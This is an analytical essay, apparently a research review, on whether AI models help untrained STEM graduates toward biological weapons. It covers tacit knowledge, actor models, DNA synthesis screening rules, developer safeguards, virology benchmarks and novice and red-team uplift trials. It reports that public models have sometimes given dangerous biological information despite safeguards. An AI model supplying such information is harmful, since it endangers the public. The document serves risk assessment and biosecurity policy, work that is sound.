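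Even skills learned under supervision may not transfer to another laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a postdoctoral researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it there but could not reproduce it at home, perhaps because of some local condition that nobody had measured. She also thinks people persist through repeated failure when they have seen someone else succeed. A novice working alone can read that a result is possible but may have no way to tell whether another attempt is worthwhile.

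Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. The case is useful because, unlike SecureBio's students and hobbyists, he meant to do harm. However, it is a single case from chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends partly on living things being less predictable than chemicals and more sensitive to how people handle them.

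AI can close the gap between learning with a teacher and learning alone only if a model can do what the teacher does. A model can answer questions at any hour, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects, as reported in Hindustan Times, that a user who needs the help cannot tell when the advice is bad. The Active Site trial gives the sceptics some support, since few novices in either group finished its core tasks. For now, it seems fair to accept that a novice can learn basic techniques, but to doubt that someone working alone would learn them as quickly as students in a taught course.

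### A smaller aim

The historical programmes mostly wanted weapons that an army could use. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admired the book, complained in the roundtable that it never states clearly what counts as success. An army needs a weapon with predictable effects that does not endanger its own troops, but a person who simply wants to kill may not care about either. Hymans writes that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people in other circumstances. He found it "not very reassuring" that, by the book's account, the programme did not yet have a finished weapon of that type.

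Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined success in a footnote. She counted a weapon as effective if it could cause mass casualties when delivered, "not simply highly localized contamination". She said the accident did not count because an agent still in development is not a weapon. She had also left out an American cult that made people ill in Oregon in 1984, because its crude method was only meant to do local harm.

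This reply defends the book but limits its conclusions to mass-casualty weapons, so they don't cover someone with a smaller aim. The book counts South Africa's programme as a failure, but Hymans notes that it succeeded in its main assigned task, supplying weapons for assassinations, and that its founders would have organised it differently if they had wanted something larger. It was still a state programme with professional staff, so it shows that a smaller aim is easier but not that a novice could achieve it.

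As Amodei and Anthropic use it, the claim about the STEM graduate is also about large-scale harm. The historical programmes are relevant to that version, and Hymans, despite his criticisms, calls the lone terrorist building a weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". He wrote that in 2016, before large language models existed, so he was not judging what a person could do with one. The history is no reason to feel reassured about smaller attacks, and people who cite it against AI risk in general claim more than it supports.

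### Which skills are still in dispute

The two sides are closest on manual technique. Olvera and SecureBio's scientists agree that people learn it by practice, and SecureBio's estimate that this takes weeks without supervision is compatible with a student needing 50 attempts. They disagree about how much proficiency matters. Olvera emphasises the many small judgments that distinguish a practised worker from a beginner, while SecureBio thinks a beginner's work is often good enough.

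SecureBio and Olvera disagree more about recognising familiar failures. SecureBio expects people to learn this in weeks or months because the remedies are in print. Olvera describes cultures failing in an improvised laboratory for weeks before the person understands why, if they ever do. A model could help a lot here, because language models are good at matching a described symptom to a known cause. But the novice has to notice the symptom first, and repeated attempts help much less if the person cannot tell a failure from a success.

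Everyone agrees that adapting a procedure to a new place is a harder skill, and SecureBio allows months to years for it. They disagree about how often a person needs it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks procedures always need changing in a new place, even for experts. If many procedures tolerate error, as SecureBio argues, some should also tolerate a change of place. Automation might eventually reduce the need, but Olvera points out that today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects and that experts must recalibrate them for each new task.

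Nobody claims that a novice can acquire expert judgment quickly. SecureBio argues that some of this judgment, and some communal knowledge, may be unnecessary for a dangerous result, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that nobody can do without either. Watching novices learn harmless techniques will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the task requires.

The concept of tacit knowledge may also be too loose for assessing the threat. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an academic article from the years after the September 2001 attacks, found existing ideas of it insufficient for that task. In the Federation of American Scientists report, experts list tacit knowledge among the reasons AI uplift is hard to measure. SecureBio's ranking is an improvement because it at least gives a time for each skill. Researchers could check those times by having novices do harmless versions of the work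 without a teacher.

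## The case that a novice's skill is not what decides the risk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree about how quickly a graduate could learn laboratory work, but both treat that person's skill as the thing to measure. Other people who study biological risk think the risk depends more on who else the models help, how many people would ever attempt an attack, and whether a capable person could get the necessary help and materials.

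### People who already have some training

Critics of novice trials argue that AI models help trained people before they help novices. Someone with a few years of laboratory experience knows what to ask, can often tell when an answer is wrong, and recognises a good result. By the time untrained people can finish difficult laboratory work with a model's help, partly trained people may have had useful help from one for years. A developer that waited for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards would then act late.

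These critics worry most about people who know enough biology to do much of the work but are held up by a few gaps, such as a procedure that keeps failing. A model might fill one or two gaps for such a person, while a beginner has too many and a leading specialist has few. Past cases offer some support, since Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a biodefence researcher. But both cases date from before language models, when untrained people had little chance of success, so they are weak evidence about who would try now.

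Developers' thresholds don't fit people with only some biology training well. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 concerns well-funded teams making novel weapons. A model might reach neither threshold if it enabled someone with a master's degree in biology to make a known weapon but was no use to a physics graduate. Google's wording could cover this case because it depends on the actor's resources. Testing for it is harder, though, because trained people differ so much that researchers struggle to set a baseline.

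Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank. They think the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organised groups. Their complaint is about priorities, so it could be right even if the danger from novices is also growing.

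### How the number of steps changes the likely culprit

Nelson had already studied the choice between weak and powerful actors with Anders Sandberg. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the number of actors falls steeply as their power rises, following what mathematicians call a power law. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The actor must succeed at every step. If there are *n* equally hard steps, then for actors of a given power:

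expected successes = number of actors × (chance of success at each step)ⁿ

Suppose 10,000 weak actors and 10 powerful ones all attempt a task. Each weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step, and each powerful one has a 90% chance. If the task has two steps, about 100 weak actors and 8 powerful ones succeed. With three steps, the numbers are about 10 and 7. With five steps, the expected numbers are 0.1 and about 6.

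Suppose an AI model raises the weak actors' chance of success at each of the five steps from 10% to 20%. Their expected successes rise to about 3, still fewer than the powerful actors'. If the chance at each step rises to 30%, the weak actors' expected successes rise to about 24, four times as many as the powerful actors'. So even if skilled actors are the main danger today, moderate help to novices at every step could quickly change that.

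If the steps vary in difficulty, however, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one mainly limits an actor, so help with the easier ones achieves little. Montague (2023) describes their paper as showing that amateurs, taken together, pose most of the danger, although they claim this in the abstract only for attacks with few steps. Montague also notes that one much harder step might overturn the conclusion. Using the model to judge who is more dangerous therefore requires knowing how many steps are hard, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree about.

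### Group size, motive and success rate

The main reply to critics of novice trials is that novices far outnumber trained people, as in Righetti's illustration. But most people who could succeed would never try. The expected number of successful attacks is the size of the group times the share who try times the share of attempts that succeed.

The figures below are invented. They assume that one person in a million in each group makes an attempt over some period.

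| Group | People | Attempts | Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | Expected successes without | Expected successes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 200,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People with some training | 2 million | 2 | 2% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Novice graduates | 20 million | 20 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The novices have the largest relative gain, at tenfold, but the partly trained group adds the most expected attacks. In a trial of novices alone, 999 in 1,000 would still fail, and the trial would miss most of the increase in risk. If the model instead raised the novices' success rate to 1%, they would account for 0.2 expected attacks, as many as the partly trained group. A group ten times as large needs only a tenth of the success rate to produce the same number of expected attacks.

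Motive can also change how the groups rank. Amodei suspects that people with scientific training are less inclined to kill. If partly trained people were only a tenth as likely as novices to make an attempt, their expected attacks would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, the same as the novices'. Researchers can measure success rates on harmless tasks, but they have no comparable way to measure motive. Risk also depends on the harm from each attack, and a specialist's might be deadlier.

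### How many people would try

David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University also concludes that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use them in an attack.

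Making a weapon also requires persistence. A person might have to work through months of failures while spending money and risking discovery, and many who begin in anger would presumably give up. A model could help them persist by explaining each failure, or discourage them by showing how much work remained. A trial with paid volunteers cannot show which effect would be stronger, because the volunteers' reasons for continuing are so different.

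Someone who wants to kill also has options other than biological weapons. Olvera points out that the planning help AI gives a would-be biological attacker also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. She concludes that AI has not yet changed the choice facing someone who wants to cause harm very much, but thinks this could change if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or if economic upheaval left more people wanting revenge.

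*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead attributes the rarity of attacks mostly to technological limits. It predicts that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Both explanations fit the small number of attacks. People with doctorates face fewer technical limits and still do not attack, which favors Manheim's explanation. But Amodei would answer that years of training select for people with stable lives and a lot to lose, so others may not show the same restraint.

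Even a very rare motive could matter in a large enough population. If the 2001 letters were the only attack by a specialist in 25 years, and about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology, as Righetti estimates, then the rate is one attack per 3.75 million person-years. At that rate, 20 million STEM graduates with the same ability and inclination would carry out about five attacks a year on average. A single event is very weak evidence, and the usual statistical range runs from about one attack every seven years to about 30 a year. No model gives every graduate a specialist's ability, and the 2001 attack was far smaller than the catastrophes Amodei fears. Still, the calculation shows why the good record of specialists does not by itself mean that it would be safe for many more people to have their ability.

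The number of failed or abandoned attempts is even less certain. Attacks and arrests become public, but a person who gives up after a few weeks may leave no record. AI developers can see some early interest that would otherwise stay hidden, and in September 2026 Anthropic described requests to Claude that it had blocked. But a blocked request shows only that somebody asked, and that person might be a student, a novelist, a scientist or someone testing the filter. Even someone with bad intentions may have had no laboratory. Such accounts also leave out people who used another company's model or no AI at all. For these reasons, they can't be used to estimate the share of the population that would make a serious attempt.

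### What developers' safeguards do

Someone with the motive and enough skill would still need access to a model's help. Developers restrict that access in several ways:

- **Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- **Filters** are separate programs that check requests and answers, and block the ones they judge dangerous.
- **Account monitoring** looks for worrying patterns across a user's conversations, so that the company can investigate or close the account.
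- **Vetted access** gives fuller answers to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind-6.

These defences should work better against Amodei's main concern, help that lasts for weeks, because a long project gives a company many chances to detect it. If the company had only a 10% chance of catching each dangerous exchange, and the exchanges were independent, a project that needed 50 of them would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice. In practice they are unlikely to be independent. A weakness that lets one dangerous exchange through may also let the next one through, so the chance of escaping notice could be much higher.

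The evidence on how well safeguards work is mixed. The full safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra held in SecureBio's test. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another forum post, quotes a New York Times investigation which concluded that publicly available models had given dangerous information about biological weapons. That is good evidence that safeguards on public models have sometimes failed, but it does not show how often they fail, whether the answers were correct, or whether a novice could have used them.

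Developers also work with outside groups. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* describes a programme from July 2026 that aims to prevent misuse of Google DeepMind's models and to help governments and scientists respond to outbreaks. The company reports more than 15 partnerships, but that number is little evidence of how much misuse the programme prevents. None of these controls applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

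### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Other protections apply to materials, whichever AI model a person used. Scientists often order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which screen orders. Gammack describes this process from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier checks whether an ordered sequence is linked to a pathogen, a toxin or another biological risk. If it is, the supplier investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

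The sequence check is the same for novices and specialists. The customer check is probably harder for a novice to pass, because a graduate with no laboratory has more to explain than someone whose employer does related research. Screening may therefore stop the STEM graduate more reliably than the trained people whom critics of novice trials worry about.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations began work on nucleic acid screening after scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis in 2002. In the mid-2000s they developed screening software that companies could choose to use. The US health department later issued guidance, explained in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommending that suppliers verify recipients of risky sequences and that everyone involved keep records of the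 transfers.

Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business. Suppliers have therefore asked the government to regulate them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI backed them by signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider it one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available. AI companies have an interest in saying so, since the burden of screening falls mostly on another industry. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the letter too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

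### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that organisations receiving federal money for life sciences research must use certified suppliers whenever they buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

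To qualify, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and may be used offline only to a limited extent, under conditions NIST has verified. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers itself, whereas the old system relied on their assurances. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

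The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A novice working alone would normally have no federal grant, so the policy affects them only if suppliers apply the same checks to all customers. NTI thinks suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may do so, but nothing requires it. A future administration could also revise the policy, because it is not a law. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The House has a related bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in its next term.

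Three biosecurity researchers welcomed the US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some important terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that ordering synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

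Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers who want to sell to the American market may adopt American requirements even without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts under way.

### How well screening works

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets set by the funder Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The industry presumably falls short of at least one of these targets now. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, which is a good reason not to publish detailed results.

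Screening software also needs regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in October 2025 researchers found a gap in the software during computer tests. They did not show that the sequences would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. The episode shows that screening can miss things, but that the industry can repair a fault quickly when researchers report it privately. Regulators have sometimes been slower. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) complained on 2 October 2026 that a federal standard would change in 11 days and the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised.

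Imperfect screening can still reduce the risk considerably. If it stopped half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed, it would halve the expected number of attacks, whatever the success rates at the other stages. It would do less against people who could find another route, and Gammack warns that one supplier's failure can undermine the screening done by all the others.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

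Governments can also reduce the harm an attack would do. On 24 October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI against biological threats. The lab will first work on detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

The UK government is contributing £100 million to the AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. The companies' share consists of computing, credits for using their models, technical support and "trusted access" to capable models, so the lab will not have £300 million in cash to spend. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the government is spending another £65 million on disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

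The lab's first projects aim for earlier detection and faster vaccines. These will not stop a novice from making a weapon, but they would help against an attack by anyone, skilled or not, and against a natural outbreak. Gronvall makes a similar case for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Amodei's objection still applies, because a disease can spread while governments organise their response, and the lab has yet to show how much it can shorten that delay.

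## How much models help novices on written biology tasks

All three arguments depend partly on how much a model adds to what a novice already knows. Researchers have mostly studied this with written tests, which are cheap and safe to run.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers cite SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test more often than any other test. It has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, especially why experiments fail. SecureBio aimed it at methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out overtly hazardous material.

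OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes how the test works. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. To get any credit, a person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio tested 36 expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

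The experts' average of 22% is low partly because the scoring is strict, giving credit only for judging every statement in a question correctly. Suppose every question had six statements and a person had the same, independent chance of judging each one correctly. Someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22% (0.78⁶), and someone who tossed a coin for each would score about 1.6%. A model that scored 56% would have judged about 91% of statements correctly. That is well ahead of the experts' 78%, but the gap is smaller than the one between 56% and 22%.

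The 2024 and 2025 scores below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on this test. The 2026 scores come from SecureBio and OpenAI.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | about 54% |
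| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 56% |

Models had therefore passed the average expert by the end of 2024. In SecureBio's testing, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who took the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. SecureBio has three other knowledge tests, covering common molecular biology methods, work with human pathogens, and facts that only a handful of specialists know. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests.

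Scores are comparable only when testers use the same questions and allow the same tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, uses only the 107 text questions from a 279-question version of the virology test. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on the specialist-facts test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison had not.

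### What refusals do to a score

A model may refuse questions it could answer correctly, so testers have to decide how to count refusals. Astra scores 56% on the virology test if refusals count as wrong, and 63% if OpenAI counts them as right to get a cautious upper limit. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, and it measured 57.8% on a pre-release version.

How refusals are counted matters more on a set of 60 questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The answers are supposed to be known only to people who have tried a procedure or know others in the field. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong, well below the experts, and 90.0% with them counted as right, well above the experts.

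GPT-Rosalind-6, the version for approved laboratories, has the same parameters but refuses less, so its results help narrow this down. Infobae reports that it scored 78.3% on these questions, or 85.0% with refusals counted as right. If the two versions differ only in refusals, the underlying model probably scores between those figures, close to the experts' score. Part of Astra's 90% must then be credit for refusing questions it would have got wrong.

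Leaving refusals out of the score can also mislead. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's human pathogen questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest, but the questions it answered may have been easier than average.

### Which experts the model beats

How a model compares with experts also depends on how well the experts do. OpenAI has two troubleshooting tests in which the model must write its own answer. The first has 108 questions about finding errors in common published procedures. Scientists with doctorates also took this test, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%. Astra scored 41%. The second has 156 questions based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36% on it, and Astra scored 48%.

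Astra's scores on the two tests differ by seven points, while the experts' differ by about 18. Astra beat the experts on the second test mostly because they scored much lower on it than on the first. Different groups of experts took the two tests (19 people and 12 people), which may explain some of the difference between the experts' scores.

OpenAI thinks the Gryphon questions and the test of unpublished procedures may be close to no longer distinguishing better models from worse ones, and is considering retiring both. Newer tests require more than knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. That is useful for judging how much a model could help a working scientist, but novices have trouble with much earlier steps.

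### A study of novices with and without models

A model's own score doesn't show how much of its knowledge a novice can use. Researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, studied this directly and published their results in February 2026.

Zhang and colleagues divided their 57 participants by background. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the knowledge questions over two months. The other 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The people most like Amodei's graduate therefore did not answer the knowledge questions. A physicist might do better on them than a film graduate, with or without a model, so it is hard to say whether a model would help the physicist more or less.

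The researchers relied on participants to report their own experience, and at least one participant mentioned past laboratory work in the notes. Some participants had also tested language models or written prompts before, so they may have been better at using a model than most novices.

There were eight sets of tasks:

| Task set | What it covers | Time limit | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 1.5 hours | 60 |
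| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading papers and figures | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 6 hours | 20 |
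| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding problems linked to laboratory work | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 13 hours | 1 |

On the knowledge questions, each person alternated between working with and without models, which reduces the effect of differences in ability. On the coding tasks and the long exercise, the researchers randomly assigned people to one condition. People working without models could search the web but had to avoid search engines' AI summaries. Nobody could be certain that they obeyed, but most of the people answering written questions worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat.

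Participants with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. These were leading models in mid-2025. The best score on the virology test has since risen from o3's 44% to roughly 56%, so a repeat of the study today might find a larger gain.

### How large the gain was

Across all the tasks, participants got about 5% right with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, so accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with models. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is the gain in the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Starting from odds of 5 to 95, a 4.16-fold gain gives a success rate of about 18%, and the ends of the interval give about 12% and 27%.

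The gain is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but participants with models still got more than four answers in five wrong, because even tripling a 5% success rate only raises it to 15%.

Strict scoring makes the ratio look even bigger. On the virology test, participants scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, a 5.4-fold gain. If every question had six statements, as in the earlier example, the same answers would mean they went from judging about 61% of statements correctly to about 81%, a 1.3-fold gain. That is still a real improvement, from a little better than guessing to slightly better than the experts' 78%. Zhang and colleagues also scored three of the sets with partial credit, and participants with models did better on that measure too.

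Experts had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with models outscored them on three. Novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the human pathogen test, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts did better on the molecular biology methods test, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

The novices had up to 90 minutes for each multiple-choice question, at least three times as long as the experts. The extra time may explain part of the novices' lead over the experts. It cannot explain the gain from using a model, because novices without one had the same limit.

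Results on the coding problems varied widely. The average score on one rose from 17% to 78%, the largest gain in the study, while everyone in both groups scored zero on another.

The 13-hour exercise was the only set on which models didn't improve scores. Participants scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the help a novice gets from a model is in finding the right document and making sense of it quickly, which is close to Olvera's view that models mainly make published procedures easier to find. However, only 15 people did this exercise, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

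On most of the other sets, the scores of people using models kept rising as they worked, while the scores of people without models barely changed. This fits Amodei's argument that the danger comes from sustained help, though the study covers hours and he is concerned about weeks or months.

### Why models often did better alone

On most sets, the best model working alone scored higher than people using models. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and people using models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. A novice who copied the best model's answers in molecular biology would have scored well above the experts.

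Part of this gap arises because the researchers knew afterwards which model had done best on each set, while participants had to choose without that information. Most participants (83%) tried at least once to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone without biology training has little basis for choosing between two confident explanations, so checking could lead them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

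Participants may also have misjudged what was helping them. They most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% named catching errors. But the researchers' analysis of the participants' notes suggests that correcting major errors did more to raise scores. This is only a hint about how people could use models better, because an AI model classified the notes and the estimate is imprecise.

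The participants did not elicit the best performance the models were capable of, so the measured uplift is probably lower than a more practised user would get from the same models. People might close some of the gap just by learning when to trust the answers, even if the models don't improve. A developer that tests its model on inexperienced users could therefore underestimate what those users will be able to do a year later.

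Deferring to the model was a good strategy because the questions contained all the necessary information and the models usually did better than the users. It would be riskier in a laboratory, where the model has only the information the user provides. Even on written tasks, people sometimes improved on the models' results. On Humanity's Last Exam, participants with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, which may explain part of that result.

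Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with model access had little difficulty with safeguards. This figure counts everyone whose notes showed no sign of difficulty.

### From a written score to a laboratory

A high score is good evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, and the novice study shows that people without training can get some of it from the model. This weakens one part of the sceptics' case, since a model can supply many of the details that experts know but rarely write down. OpenAI chose its four tests because it thinks that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. But a written test can cover only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion that the model counts as High.

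Experts also write the questions, which does part of the task for the novice. Someone reading a question about a failed experiment already knows that it failed and which details might matter. Novices in the Active Site trial had to work this out for themselves, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that models often gave them wrong advice.

Multiple-choice questions give away more than open-answer ones because the right answer is among the options. One participant working without models on the human pathogen test focused on the options and ignored most of the scenario, because eliminating answers was easier than solving the problem. In a laboratory, nobody has a list of explanations guaranteed to include the right one. Open-answer tests avoid this problem, and written plans judged by expert panels test more of the work, but neither requires anyone to handle materials.

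Most of the questions are also short and separate, so a wrong answer to one does not affect the next, whereas a mistake in a laboratory could ruin later steps. The tests are harder than laboratory work in one respect, because participants never learn that an answer was wrong and so cannot try again. Someone doing real work can sometimes see that a step has failed and go back to the model for a better answer. A success rate of 17% per question could therefore understate how often novices would eventually complete steps that are easy to repeat and where failure is obvious.

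Written test scores probably overstate how well novices would do on laboratory steps where failure is hidden, because novices were bad at judging their own answers. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without models. The models also made people more confident overall. A confident mistake loses one mark on a written test, but a novice in a laboratory who felt equally sure would carry on to the next step.

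## What expert red teams and developers' own trials show

Someone who can answer separate questions may still be unable to combine the answers into a plan. Researchers test this by asking people to play an attacker and write a detailed plan for reaching a harmful goal, without handling any materials. Some participants can use a language model and the internet, while others can use only the internet. Specialists then judge the plans.

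### How specialists score a plan

The specialists normally score each plan against a rubric that lists what a sound plan must contain and gives points for each item. Ideally they don't know which plans were written with access to a model. Anthropic also counts critical failures, mistakes serious enough to ruin a plan on their own. A plan could earn 90% of the points and still have no chance of working because of one such mistake, so the number of plans with no critical failure is a better guide to danger than the average score.

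A rubric can favour people who use a model, because models write at length and many rubrics reward detail. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that people with GPT-4 gave longer and more detailed answers, but says that people who searched the web may not have written down everything they found.

The measured uplift also depends on how well the comparison group does. More time usually raises both groups' scores, though not always equally. If the model's safeguards are on, participants may spend hours trying to get an answer, so the trial partly measures the safeguards.

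### Two early studies without a clear effect

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that RAND ran with language models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three played attackers for seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Each of the 12 main teams was supposed to include someone with biology experience, someone used to language models and a strategist. Four of these teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two models.

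Four biologists scored the plans' science from 1 to 9, and four security specialists scored the practical side on the same scale. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a fatal weakness in one respect would lower the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 9 and 1, for example, combine to 3 instead of 5.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. The published statistics imply that the models' true effect was probably between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.8. No plan reached the scale's "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7, and even a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3.

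The models' safeguards were on. One model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the same models could have done without safeguards.

RAND's three extra teams are more relevant to the STEM graduate. Two had practical operational experience but knew very little about biology or language models. Both used a model, but their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. No similar team worked without a model, so the study can't show whether the model helped them.

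The third extra team knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations, and its plan received the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to diligent reading of published science. The judges also did not formally discuss its plan, a step that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people without biology training will always plan worse than people who have it.

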